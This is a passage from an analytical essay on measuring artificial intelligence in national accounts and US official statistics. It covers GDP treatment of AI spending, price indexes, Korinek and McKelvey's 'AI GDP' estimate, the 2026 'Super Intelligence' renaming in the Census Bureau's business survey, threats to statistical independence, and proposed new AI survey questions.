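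The length of the contract also matters. If the designer had paid $25 for a licence lasting several years, accountants would probably have counted it as investment, and GDP would have risen by $125. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* applies to AI the usual rule that a licence is an asset if the buyer expects to use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract buy a service. So if businesses switch from owning software to renting it, a country can record less investment even though they use just as much software.

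A model that a company builds for itself has no buyer, but it can still add to GDP. In another BEA example, a telephone company does $50 worth of AI research and uses it to build $50 worth of customer-service software. Accountants record both as investment, so GDP rises by $100. Highfill and colleagues "do not view AI itself as an asset type"; they treat the research and the software as the assets.

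The fourth payment is for a data centre. Say a company spends $100 million on one, including $60 million for imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Subtracting imports cancels out the $60 million of servers counted in investment, which another country produced, so buying them abroad does not shrink the economy.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. American companies design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make most of them, so the boom added much more to American spending than to American production. Estimates of how much data centres contributed to GDP growth are too high if they don't subtract these imports. Carpinelli and colleagues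 expect the new data centres to add about as much to GDP again when they start selling their services, assuming that they are as busy as existing ones and that prices hold up.

### Using AI for free

GDP captures little of the free use of AI. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) cites figures from around May 2025 of 15.5 million subscribers to ChatGPT's standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, so about 4% of users were paying for it. If a family asks a free chatbot about its tax return instead of paying an adviser $200, measured consumption of tax advice falls by $200, even if the chatbot's answer is just as good. If the family spends the $200 on something else, GDP does not fall, but it still leaves out the free advice.

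The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the new international rules, defends the usual treatment on the grounds that a free version advertises the paid one, so the price of the paid version covers the cost of both. When advertising pays for a free service, the price of the advertisers' products includes the service's cost. GDP therefore includes the company's total output, although nobody can see how much of it went to free users.

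This reasoning holds only if the company's sales cover its costs. If investors are paying for the free users, customers' bills leave out part of the cost. Even when sales do cover costs, an answer may cost far less to produce than it is worth to the person who asked.

The UN draft encourages countries to publish an extended account, which goes beyond the usual production boundary, for free services that run on advertising and users' data. It would value these services at what they cost to provide, mainly for consistency, because accountants usually value the data such companies collect for themselves at cost too. Cost is also easier to estimate than what households would pay. But under this method, if the cost of running a chatbot halves and people use it as before, the recorded value of their free use also halves.

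### What the 2025 rules change

The 2008 edition of the UN's System of National Accounts did not mention AI. The 2025 edition puts it in a class called "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems" and encourages countries to show AI as a separate item within that class. A country could then report, for example, that $80 billion of its $500 billion investment in software went on AI. The total would still be $500 billion, because AI already counted as software under the old rules. AI inside a machine is still counted as part of the machine, so the AI in a self-driving tractor is included in the value of the tractor.

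The new item is useful only if accountants can value it. They can use the price when a company sells a model, but if the company keeps the model, they usually value it at what it cost to make, as they do with research. The accounts will then show $1 billion of investment for a model that cost $1 billion, whether it earns many times that or turns out to be useless.

Training data complicates this, because the 2025 rules also treat data as an asset. The Working Group recommended leaving the cost of training data out of the value of a model built for its maker's own use, so that accountants would not count it twice, though the UN draft allows an exception for data that a company assembled for one model and cannot use again. But a company that sells its model will charge enough to cover the cost of the data, so the same model can have a higher value in the accounts if its maker sells it than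 if its maker keeps it. Coyle and Poquiz add that the value of data depends on the quality of the models trained on it, so the value of the input depends partly on the value of the output.

They also ask how accountants should treat a film or song that AI produces at almost no cost. A film that earns money for years is normally an asset. But valuing an AI-made film at cost would record it as nearly worthless, and there may be no similar film on the market to take a price from.

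Accountants also have to decide how long a model lasts. A later draft of the United Nations chapter says that AI software can improve as people use it, so assuming a long life is appropriate. This seems doubtful for the most advanced models. A model may improve after its release and still lose most of its value because a competitor has released a better one. If accountants assume that a $1 billion model lasts five years, they subtract $200 million a year for depreciation, but if they assume two years, they subtract $500 million. The shorter life doesn't change GDP, which ignores depreciation, but it lowers net product, the measure Kuznets preferred, by $300 million in each of the first two years.

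Cross-border services may be the hardest to measure. Under the UN draft, if a business in one country buys computing from a data centre in another, the second country exports a service to the first. But a cloud company can move work between data centres at any moment. If a French bakery pays an American company for AI and a data centre in Ireland does the computing, the split of the payment between Irish and American GDP will depend partly on what the company's branches in the two countries charge each other. France can at least check its imports against what its businesses buy, since all those purchases would have to come from abroad if it produced no such services itself.

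### Why the price index decides the growth rate

All the amounts so far are in current money. To find real growth, meaning growth in quantity, statisticians divide spending by a price index. Suppose customers spend $100 million on an AI service both this year and next, but the price of the same quality of service halves. They get twice as much service, so real output doubles. If statisticians miss the fall in price, they will report no growth.

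BEA had this problem with computers until the mid-1980s. It had no suitable price index for them, so it assumed that their prices never changed. A new machine twice as powerful as last year's that cost the same counted as the same amount of investment. BEA then worked with economists at IBM on a better index and introduced it in December 1985. The economists used a method called hedonic adjustment, comparing the prices of many machines to estimate how much extra buyers paid for more speed or memory.

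For example, suppose last year's computer cost $100,000 and this year's costs the same but is twice as fast. Among computers on sale at the same time, buyers pay 60% more for one that is twice as fast. Statisticians therefore count the new computer as 1.6 of the old ones rather than two, and the price for the same quality has fallen to $100,000 ÷ 1.6 = $62,500, a drop of 37.5%.

The new index created another difficulty because BEA was measuring growth at the prices of a fixed base year. As computers got cheaper, their base-year prices gave them far too much weight. In January 1996, BEA switched to chain-type measures, which keep updating the prices. Highfill and Samuels count this among the improvements that helped economists see computers' contribution to growth. Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about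 13 years to agree that information technology was making a large contribution to growth.

The hedonic method only partly works for AI. Companies that sell AI to software developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and offer stronger and weaker models at different prices. A statistician can compare those prices much as the IBM economists compared computers. But many people pay a flat monthly fee, and the company replaces the model behind it without changing the fee. Other companies add AI to office software that customers were already paying for. Coyle and Poquiz think hedonic methods suit AI services much less well than products such as cars, whose features are easy to observe and fairly stable.

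Models that companies build for themselves are harder still to price. The UN draft says that statisticians generally have to infer the price of such software from the price of its inputs, such as programmers' time. If a company spends the same amount each year on an ever better model, and wages do not change, its measured real investment will not grow. The draft also leaves out improvements that come from a model learning while in use.

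A better price index would change GDP less than one might expect, because AI is often an input. If the accounting firm's $240 buys twice as much AI as last year, the AI company's real output and the accounting firm's real input both double. If the firm produces the same advice as before, GDP does not grow, and the new index only reassigns past growth from accountants to AI companies. The index affects total GDP directly only when AI goes to households, government, investment or exports.

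### Looking for AI in the industry accounts

BEA's product tables have no category for AI, although they are detailed enough to have three for the blades of powered circular saws used in woodworking, according to Highfill and colleagues. Highfill and Samuels therefore looked for AI's effects indirectly in their February 2026 paper. They ranked 19 sectors by the share of businesses that used AI in 2022 and called the top quarter AI-intensive. They then used data for 61 industries within those sectors to check whether growth in the AI-intensive ones had increased relative to the rest in 2022 and 2023.

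They found that total factor productivity grew 2.1 percentage points a year faster in AI-intensive industries than earlier trends would predict. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that extra labour, capital and purchased inputs do not explain. Labour also contributed less to growth in these industries. But when they ranked sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the productivity effect fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The only difference between the two lists of AI-intensive sectors is that the 2018 list includes finance and the 2022 list includes education.

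This result is weak evidence because it depends on one sector, and the size of the effect is also hard to believe. In 2022 a sector was in the top quarter for AI use if at least about 7% of its businesses used AI. If those businesses produced 7% of such a sector's output, their productivity would have had to grow 30 percentage points a year faster to raise the whole sector's growth by 2.1 points. Large businesses use AI more, so the required gain would be smaller, but something other than AI probably explains most of the difference in growth. Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary.

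In a companion paper published in April, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that prices in AI-intensive industries rose by about 2.3% a year in 2022 and 2023, against 5.6% in other industries. The result held under both rankings. However, the other industries include farming, mining and transport, and food and energy prices rose sharply in 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. Highfill and Samuels make no claim about cause. They recommend collecting data on what each industry spends on AI and developing a constant-quality price index for AI, which would let economists measure AI's effect on prices directly.

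### An economy that grew by 2,600%

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tried to do without such data. They imagined that all American data centres and AI laboratories stood on an island that bought electricity and labour from the mainland and sold it AI services. The island's GDP, which they call "AI GDP", was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of American scheduled airlines.

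They started with estimates of how much electricity AI data centres use. From the types of chip in those data centres and the power each one draws, they worked out how many hours the chips ran, and multiplied the hours by what it costs to rent each chip. This gave $219 billion of computing in 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of it goes on training models and how much on running them for customers, so they assumed half each. They then assumed that AI companies earn 1.5 times what it costs to run the models:

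| | 2025, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Training, counted as investment | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| minus electricity | −11.9 |
| minus labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey subtract wages because they want to isolate what machines produce, whereas ordinary GDP includes wages in value added. Their method has the advantage of counting a free answer in the same way as a paid one, because it measures computing rather than sales.

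In current dollars, AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025. The figure for real growth uses the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token at a given level fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell by less, about 94%. For training, the figure uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two thirds a year. With these adjustments, real AI GDP grew by 2,658% in 2025.

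Nearly all the difference between 145% and 2,658% comes from the price index. The same growth in spending would give very different results with other assumptions:

| Assumed fall in price over the year | Real growth in AI GDP in 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 145% |
| 25% | 226% |
| 50% | 389% |
| 91%, as Korinek and McKelvey's result implies | about 2,600% |

Statistical agencies treat even a 20–30% annual fall in prices as exceptional. Prices of AI at a fixed level of performance have clearly fallen much faster than that, so the true figure is probably well above 226%, but it is unclear by how much.

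The main objection is that technical performance differs from economic quantity. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, argues that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some point and much less beyond it. A bookkeeper whose software already sorts every transaction correctly gains nothing from a model that scores higher on a mathematics test. The IBM economists partly answered this objection by estimating what buyers paid for extra speed. Korinek and McKelvey group models by their test scores and concede that the link between those scores and economic value is uncertain. Their index also follows the cheapest model at each level, which may not be the one most customers buy.

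Korinek and McKelvey's figures suggest how far the two ideas can diverge. At 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31.2 trillion, more than the entire GDP of the United States in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People use so much of it because it has become cheap, and many of the extra uses are presumably worth little more than they now cost. BEA had the same problem when it valued computers at base-year prices. Korinek and McKelvey do use a chained index, which gives sensible weights from one year to the next, but converting the result back into 2023 dollars makes it look comparable with GDP when it isn't.

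The error could also go the other way. A model that can do something no earlier model could do enters their index only in the month after its release, so the index misses whatever buyers gained from its arrival. The $250 billion is uncertain too, since it depends on the assumed split between training and running models and on the assumed earnings. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though not on this paper.)

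Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the improvement in AI quality had passed into final output. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that American GDP is badly wrong today. They are more concerned about the future. The gains from better computer chips were limited by how much people could do with them. AI might do the work itself, which would remove that limit, and a growing capacity to produce AI could then turn into GDP much faster. A finance ministry that relies on income tax would want some warning of this. The growth in computing capacity, about 214% in 2025, may be their most useful figure for that purpose, because it requires no judgment about what a better answer is worth.

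### Tasks and outcomes

Coyle and Poquiz doubt that any money total could show how AI is changing the economy. They compare AI to steam power. Tables of inputs and outputs, had anyone compiled them, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not that work was moving from cottages into factories. Seeing that shift would have required counts of factories and urban textile workers. The equivalent for AI is to record which tasks people do, how long those tasks take and whether software now does them. If a newspaper employed fewer reporters and had its editors check drafts written by AI, the accounts would show less spending on wages and more on software, and the editors would still have the same job title.

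They also want statisticians to measure outcomes, especially in public services, where national accountants often value output at its cost. Suppose a hospital spends $10 million a year on diagnosis, and AI lets it diagnose the same patients more accurately for $8 million. Its output would fall by a fifth if valued at cost, even though it would rise if statisticians counted correct diagnoses.

The case for outcome measures is strong in this example, but they are difficult to use widely. Patients also recover because of better drugs or milder illness, and many services have no result as clear as a correct diagnosis. Task data can't replace GDP either, because they can show that software has taken over a bookkeeper's sorting but not what the sorting was worth.

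### A separate account or a new GDP

A satellite account could show AI's place in the economy without changing GDP. BEA already has several such accounts, including ones for tourism and the digital economy. To make one, it picks the relevant products from its detailed tables, estimates what share of each belongs to the subject, and calculates how much each industry contributes. It put the digital economy at 10.0% of American GDP in 2022. An AI account and the digital economy account would both include AI software, so adding their totals would count it twice.

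Its staff would first have to decide what to include. Chips and software are obvious choices, but Highfill and colleagues are unsure whether to include the construction of data centres. The staff would then have to separate AI from everything else in each category. Chip makers' financial reports might help, but they do not always separate American production from foreign. Private firms sell more detailed data, but it can be expensive. Highfill and colleagues warn that a new account often takes years to build and usually needs money from Congress or another agency.

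Some economists want to go further and change what counts as investment. Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that a firm creates an asset that lasts for years when it reorganises its work around AI, trains its staff and builds up a library of instructions for its models, yet the accounts treat most of this spending as a running cost. Productivity can then look poor while firms are spending on these changes and unusually good when the benefits arrive. The argument resembles the one for counting software and research as investment, but this spending is harder to measure. Accountants could find invoices or payrolls for software and research, whereas hardly any firm records how much time its managers spend reorganising work around AI.

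BEA therefore has good reason to start with a satellite account. It could try several definitions and price indexes side by side, including something like AI GDP, and a mistake would not change the ratio of government debt to GDP or mislead the central bank about growth. If one treatment proved reliable, BEA could bring it into the main accounts and revise earlier years to match. The satellite account could also list harms that GDP omits, such as lost privacy, which Brookings also wants counted.

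Two changes to the core accounts should not wait for a satellite account, which would depend on them as well. The accounts need a product category for AI services, so that businesses can report what they spend on them, and a price index that adjusts for changes in the quality of those services. Neither would require a new definition of GDP. BEA already adjusts its computer and packaged software prices for quality, and it uses private data to do something similar for cloud computing.

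## What makes official figures trustworthy, and how have AI figures fared?

Hardly anyone who reads an adoption rate or a price index can check it, so readers have to judge it by its producers and the rules they followed. The UN's ten principles and the American rules set much the same standards. In 2014 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal statistics from within the president's office, issued a directive under which statistical agencies decide for themselves what to collect, which methods to use and when to publish. Congress put the directive's main duties into law in 2019.

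### The working parts of trust

Independence is the hardest part to secure, because statistical agencies belong to departments that politicians run. In September 2025, according to the American Statistical Association, George Cook became acting director of the Census Bureau. Cook was a political appointee and already an acting under secretary at the Commerce Department. Cook therefore held one job that serves the administration's policies and another that requires some distance from them, though Cook may well not have interfered with the statisticians' work.

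The Census Bureau is open about the methods of its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). It even discloses that it does not edit the answers, because the survey runs on too fast a schedule, so a business's mistaken answer stays in the figures. The Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025), a filing to OMB, also classes the results as "experimental", so the main American figure on AI adoption does not yet have the standing of the unemployment rate.

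Agencies fix their release dates in advance so that nobody can hold back a bad figure until after an election. The Census Bureau's *Tip Sheet Number 17* (2026), dated 21 August, announced that new business figures would be released on 3 September and a count of local governments on 24 September. BTOS results come out every other Thursday at 10 a.m.

Confidentiality needs to be set in law, because one official's promise does not bind the next. BTOS respondents learn in their first email or letter that replying is voluntary and that federal law keeps their answers confidential. But legislators can change such a law. Congress suspended the census confidentiality rule during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service details of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington.

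Agencies also have to correct their figures openly. A first estimate usually rests on incomplete data, as Kuznets warned in 1934, so an agency that never revised its figures would either publish very late or leave known errors in place.

### AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

President Trump complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025 and ran an online poll on a replacement in September 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the executive branch must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", and "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The stated reason was that official language should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless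 opportunities", which may justify renaming a programme but is unrelated to measuring one.

The order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" but kept the existing legal definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A bakery's software for predicting how many rolls it will sell would qualify. But the industry typically uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A baker who knew that meaning could honestly answer that the bakery had none, even though its software meets the legal definition.

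The BTOS adopted the new name in the collection that began on 19 October. Willison found both versions of the question:

| | Old wording | Wording from 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" | "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" |
| Period | "In the last two weeks" | The same |
| Kind of use | "in any of its business functions" | The same |
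| Examples | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition | Data analysis, forecasting or pricing, customer-service agents, computer vision for quality control, and generative SI for marketing, design or coding |

The examples seem to have changed at the same time as the name, and they may matter just as much. The old ones were mostly techniques, while the new ones are uses. An accountant who did not recognise ChatGPT in "natural language processing" might recognise it in "generative SI for marketing". The new examples could therefore raise the rate while the new name lowered it. If each moved it by two points, the effects would cancel out and the published series would show neither.

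### What the first results can show

In the last round with the old wording, 24.6% of businesses said they used AI. Kent Applied gives 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two rounds. With about 20,000 answers in each round, the simple formula gives a margin of error of nearly one percentage point for the difference between two rounds, so the initial fall of 0.4 points could be due to chance.

Two reasonable ways of estimating the effect of the new wording give opposite answers. The first extends the earlier trend. The rate had risen from 21.8% in late July to 24.6% in early October, or nearly 0.6 points a round. At that pace it would have reached about 25.2% and then 25.7% in the next two rounds, so the new wording seems to have lowered it by 1.0 and 0.7 points.

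The other way is to compare each panel with itself. The panels that answered the two new rounds had last answered twelve weeks earlier, and their rates had since risen by 2.4 points from 21.8% and by 2.6 points from 22.4%. Between May and mid-July, twelve-week gains had ranged from 1.5 to 2.4 points. By this comparison, the new wording did not lower the rates and may have raised them slightly, though faster adoption by the autumn could also explain the larger gains.

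The share of businesses answering "do not know" is a clearer sign of trouble. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported on 3 December that 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used the technology, up from about a tenth in late 2025. In health care, 27.6% said yes and 63.0% said no in the last round before the change, which leaves about 9% for "do not know". The increase is therefore probably around four points. It fits the idea that the new name confused people, but IBTimes UK rightly notes that nobody has established a link.

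These extra uncertain answers also affect the adoption rate, because the Bureau includes them in the total. If 10% of businesses did not know before the change and 13.9% did not know in the round with 25.0% adoption, the share using AI among businesses that gave a definite answer rose by 1.7 points, from 27.3% to 29.0%. The published rate rose by only 0.4 points.

Giving half of one panel the old wording and half the new could have separated the effect of the wording from real growth. Read literally, the order ruled this out, because half the forms would have used the old name. But the Bureau's new question also includes the old name, in a phrase beginning "formerly referred to as", which probably did more than anything else to protect the series.

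Relabelling old data would do more harm than renaming the question. The data file Willison downloaded at the start of November seems to have shown the new question beside answers businesses had given to the old one. Anyone relying on that file alone would misdate the change in wording. The White House's fact sheet also applied the new name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

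### Did anyone test it?

In its 2025 filing, the Census Bureau said it would send OMB any substantive change to the survey's content and announce 30 days of public comment. Only 20 days passed between Trump signing the order and the first new questionnaire, so the usual comment period cannot have taken place between them. The Bureau may have treated the change as non-substantive, as it had planned to do with the final wording of its AI supplement. That classification would be easier to defend for the new name, which came with an explanation, than for a new list of examples.

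The Bureau was following its ordinary procedure for other surveys at the time. The Census Project's *August 2026 Census Project Update* (2026) lists a request for comments on changes to two surveys of state and local government, due on 19 October, the same day the Bureau began asking about Super Intelligence in the BTOS.

However, the lack of testing is probably a greater loss than the lack of public comment. When the Bureau invited comments on the whole BTOS in December 2024, it received none. The first aim in the Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024) was to learn whether respondents could answer the AI questions as intended. There is no sign that anyone checked this for "Super Intelligence". The Bureau gives the executive order as its only reason for the change.

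In November 2025, statisticians interviewed businesses before widening the question's wording to find uses it had missed. But in October 2026, the Bureau changed the wording within three weeks to comply with a presidential order.

The Bureau might have had time for interviews. Inside the Suits points out that the order set no deadline for switching, and other departments have been slower or less thorough. Giella found in December that officials had mostly complied, but that the State Department's page for Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative, called it an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times. Six of the 12 project descriptions in an Energy Department announcement used "AI". By then, an internal State Department cable had extended the new name to emails, speeches and job titles, but not to legal language or historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department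 orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". A California firm could therefore receive a federal form about SI and a state form about AI, and reasonably think they were about different things.

### A commissioner loses her job

The renaming probably did little damage to the adoption rate, and nothing suggests that Trump wanted to push the figure up or down. His dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics a year earlier threatened independence more directly, because it followed an unwelcome result.

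On 1 August 2025 the bureau estimated that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

The revisions were large, but they came from the bureau's usual process. The bureau publishes its first estimate soon after the month ends, before many employers have replied, and revises it twice as late replies arrive. The 258,000 jobs were about 0.16% of all American payroll jobs, but the monthly change is also small relative to the total, so a tiny error in the total can greatly alter the estimated change. Career staff compile the estimate, and former commissioners have said they saw it only when it was finished.

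The dismissal also gives the next commissioner a reason to wait for more data before publishing, or to spread a correction over several months, because a large revision could end their career. Even if the commissioner does neither, readers may suspect otherwise whenever the figures are favorable.

Nicholas Bloom, Erica Groshen, Duncan Hobbs and Michael Strain used the dismissal as a natural experiment, a change that researchers can study but did not arrange, to estimate what reliable statistics are worth. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *BLS Data, School Phone Bans, and AI’s Effects on Labor Markets* (2026), they found that uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply, and they put the near-term cost to growth and job creation at $20 billion. They argue that businesses and officials hedge their decisions when they cannot fully trust the figures, so they invest and hire less.

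They also estimate that reliable statistics yield about $25 in benefits for every dollar of the bureau's budget. On a budget of $704 million, that comes to $17.6 billion a year.

Both estimates are uncertain because the weak jobs report came out on the same day as the dismissal, and Trump had announced new tariffs the evening before. Either could have made businesses more cautious. Groshen used to run the bureau, so she may be inclined to think well of its work. But even if the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate, it would be two and a half times what the bureau costs. The $25 is an average for everything the bureau does, so Congress cannot infer from it what another dollar for AI statistics would bring.

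### When people stop answering

Official figures can also become unreliable without any politician interfering. Britain's Office for National Statistics measures unemployment with its Labour Force Survey. In 2013 nearly half of the households in the sample took part, but by 2023 fewer than one in five did. The pandemic had stopped interviewers from visiting homes, though the response rate was already falling. In October 2023 the office held back the survey's estimates because it no longer considered them reliable. It resumed publishing them in February 2024, but labelled them as in development. The Bank of England had to set interest rates without knowing how far to trust the unemployment rate.

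The response rate for the BTOS is even lower, at about one in ten. Its sample is very large, so its results fluctuate less than the British ones did. But British economists could compare their survey with tax records, which count employees independently, and see that something was wrong. No tax record shows which firms use AI, so the BTOS adoption rate could be just as inaccurate without anyone noticing.

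People who worry about who will see their survey answers can protect themselves simply by not replying. Many others ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to distrust of the government, such as being busy or not answering calls from unknown numbers.

### Where service ends and interference begins

Some would say these worries about politics are overdone, because official statistics have always served governments. The US Senate requested the 1934 report, Congress chose the method for the 1937 count of the unemployed, and Gilbert's version of GNP prevailed partly because it suited a president who was arming the country. Voters elect the government and taxpayers pay for the statistics, so it would be odd if unelected statisticians alone decided what to measure.

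The BTOS works this way too. The Small Business Administration wanted to know what kinds of extreme weather were costing businesses money, so the Census Bureau proposed a question listing thirteen kinds. OMB, which is part of the president's office, has to approve the questionnaire, including wording the Bureau has already tested. For part of 2025, it kept the Bureau's plan for testing the AI questions on hold.

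This argument is right that a government may choose the subjects it wants statistics on, such as storms or AI, but it should not decide how statisticians measure them or what they find. The Argentine government plainly interfered in 2007, when it replaced the officials in charge of its consumer price index. For years afterwards, the official inflation rate was around 10%, while independent estimates were more than twice as high.

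The renaming of AI was a much milder case, but it was still improper. A survey question has to use words that respondents understand in the same way as the people who wrote it. Trump may call federal programmes what he likes, and he considers "Super Intelligence" the more accurate term, but that doesn't show that businesses would understand it better in a survey. It would have been ordinary for the White House to ask the Bureau to test both names and keep the one businesses understood better.

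A 2026 order from the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau's parent, is harder to judge. It bans "noise infusion", the practice of making small random changes to figures before publishing them so that nobody can work out an individual's answer. Suppose a county has two breweries, one with 40 workers and the other with 60. If the Bureau publishes the total of 100, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many workers the other has. To prevent this, the Bureau could publish 97 instead, or publish nothing.

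The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports complaints that the department bypassed the usual expert review for such a large change. The department used an internal directive, which does not require public comment. Jarosz, a critic of the order, told NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that it "takes the experts out of the process". The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order as a better balance between confidentiality, accuracy and the amount of data the Bureau can publish, but concedes there will be tradeoffs.

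An elected government is entitled to a view on how much accuracy to give up for privacy, since that is partly a political question. But the department also settled the technical question of which method best achieves that balance. If the Bureau may not blur a figure, it will sometimes have to withhold it. The figures most likely to be withheld are those for small towns and rare occupations, which a local training agency would need if AI started replacing people's work in its area.

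## How could a system of AI statistics be built?

Most American proposals for better AI statistics would add questions to existing surveys, which is cheaper and quicker than starting new ones. These proposals build on one sentence in the documents accompanying the 2026 federal budget, in which Congress "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including lost, new and displaced jobs. The sentence doesn't order the bureau to act, though supporters call it a directive.

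Nine senators from both parties quoted it in a letter to the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau on 5 March (U.S. Senate, 2026). They wrote that official data on AI and work lagged well behind private data, and suggested adding AI questions to three surveys. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it was reviewing the letter. In June the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published draft questions for two of the surveys and argued for leaving the third unchanged in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

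### New questions for workers

The Foundation wants three questions added to the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the unemployment rate. Interviewers would ask whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The same interview covers each person's job and hours. Interviewers also return to households a year later, so researchers could see whether bookkeepers who used AI one spring were more or less likely than other bookkeepers to have a job the next spring.

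However, one member of a household often answers for everybody. A father may know that his daughter works for an insurer but not whether she uses a chatbot there, and the draft question allows only "yes" or "no". BLS could at least estimate the resulting error by comparing people who answered for themselves with people whose relatives answered for them.

A yearly supplement would add 21 questions. Workers who use AI would answer up to 20 of them, on subjects such as the tasks they use it for, the time it saves and the training they have had. Workers who don't use AI would answer about seven, including one on their main reason for not using it. Answers to that question could help test whether confidentiality rules explain why so few medical secretaries use AI.

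The Foundation also wants AI questions in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades. A new cohort starts in 2027, and BLS is already testing the questionnaire. If the first round omits these questions, nobody will be able to find out reliably in 2040 how often a person used AI for schoolwork in 2027.

Some of the draft questions need more work. To measure task substitution, the Foundation would ask workers whether they had used AI "to perform tasks that you previously did without it". A worker who has a chatbot correct the letters she writes could say yes, and so could one who has it write them for her. In the youth survey, students could answer that AI would have no effect on their job prospects, but employed people could choose only "improve", "worsen" or "don't know". Workers might therefore seem more uncertain than students because they couldn't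 answer "no effect". Cognitive testing would probably catch both mistakes.

The name has also become a problem since June, because the Foundation's introduction to the questions calls generative AI "a type of artificial intelligence", a term the September executive order tells federal agencies not to use.

### Occupation and hours in wage records

Most states don't ask for a worker's occupation, hours or place of work in the quarterly wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. The Foundation proposes adding these, which would show some changes that surveys miss. If the accounting firm with seven bookkeepers did not replace one who left, its next report would list six. If it kept all seven but shortened their week, the report would show fewer hours. The partner would not have to judge whether AI was responsible for either change, but the reports would not identify the cause.

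The main advantage of wage records is their size. A survey of 60,000 workers would find only about 60 people in an occupation that employs one worker in every thousand. By the formula for a simple random sample, its estimate of the occupation's size would have a margin of error of about 25% either way, so a 10% fall in employment could easily go unnoticed. Wage records would cover nearly all of the roughly 160,000 people in the occupation, with no sampling error.

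The senators had suggested using the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) to collect the occupation and wages of everyone a business hired and everyone who left. The Foundation objects that JOLTS was designed to collect totals, such as the number of people hired that month, rather than details about individuals. Some businesses might stop replying because of the extra work, and only 7,000 to 8,000 complete the form each month as it is.

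The senators also wanted JOLTS to include a question on how many hires, vacancies and layoffs were "directly related" to AI. A manager could answer only by guessing what the business would have done without AI. Two of the nine senators, Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, have a bill, the AI Jobs Clarity Act, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) connects with the letter. It would have companies report the layoffs they attribute to AI, which would require the same kind of guess.

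Better wage records would take longer to arrange than new survey questions, because the states decide what to collect. Congress could require the new information, pay for states' new computer systems, or offer a common format that states could adopt voluntarily. Employers would also have to match their job titles to official occupations, which can be difficult because an "associate" might be a lawyer or a shop assistant. The Foundation suggests that language models could help with this. Even then, the records would leave out most freelancers.

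### Money and a legal basis

Some important labour surveys have no express basis in law, as Kelly (2026) points out in *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would give a firmer legal basis to JOLTS, the youth survey and a survey of how Americans use their time. It would also require the Census Bureau to ask about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) every quarter for ten years, and the Labor and Commerce departments to publish a yearly report on AI and the workforce.

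In a separate letter dated 21 April, senators asked for $8 million for AI data in the BTOS, $10 million for a larger CPS sample and $20 million to modernise the CPS (U.S. Senate, 2026). The $30 million for the CPS is about 4% of the $708.5 million that BLS was due to receive for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Poised to Get Slight Funding Increase, Stay Within Labor* (2026). That budget grew by less than 1%, below inflation, so without new money BLS would probably have to cut something else to pay for AI questions.

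### Getting figures from AI companies

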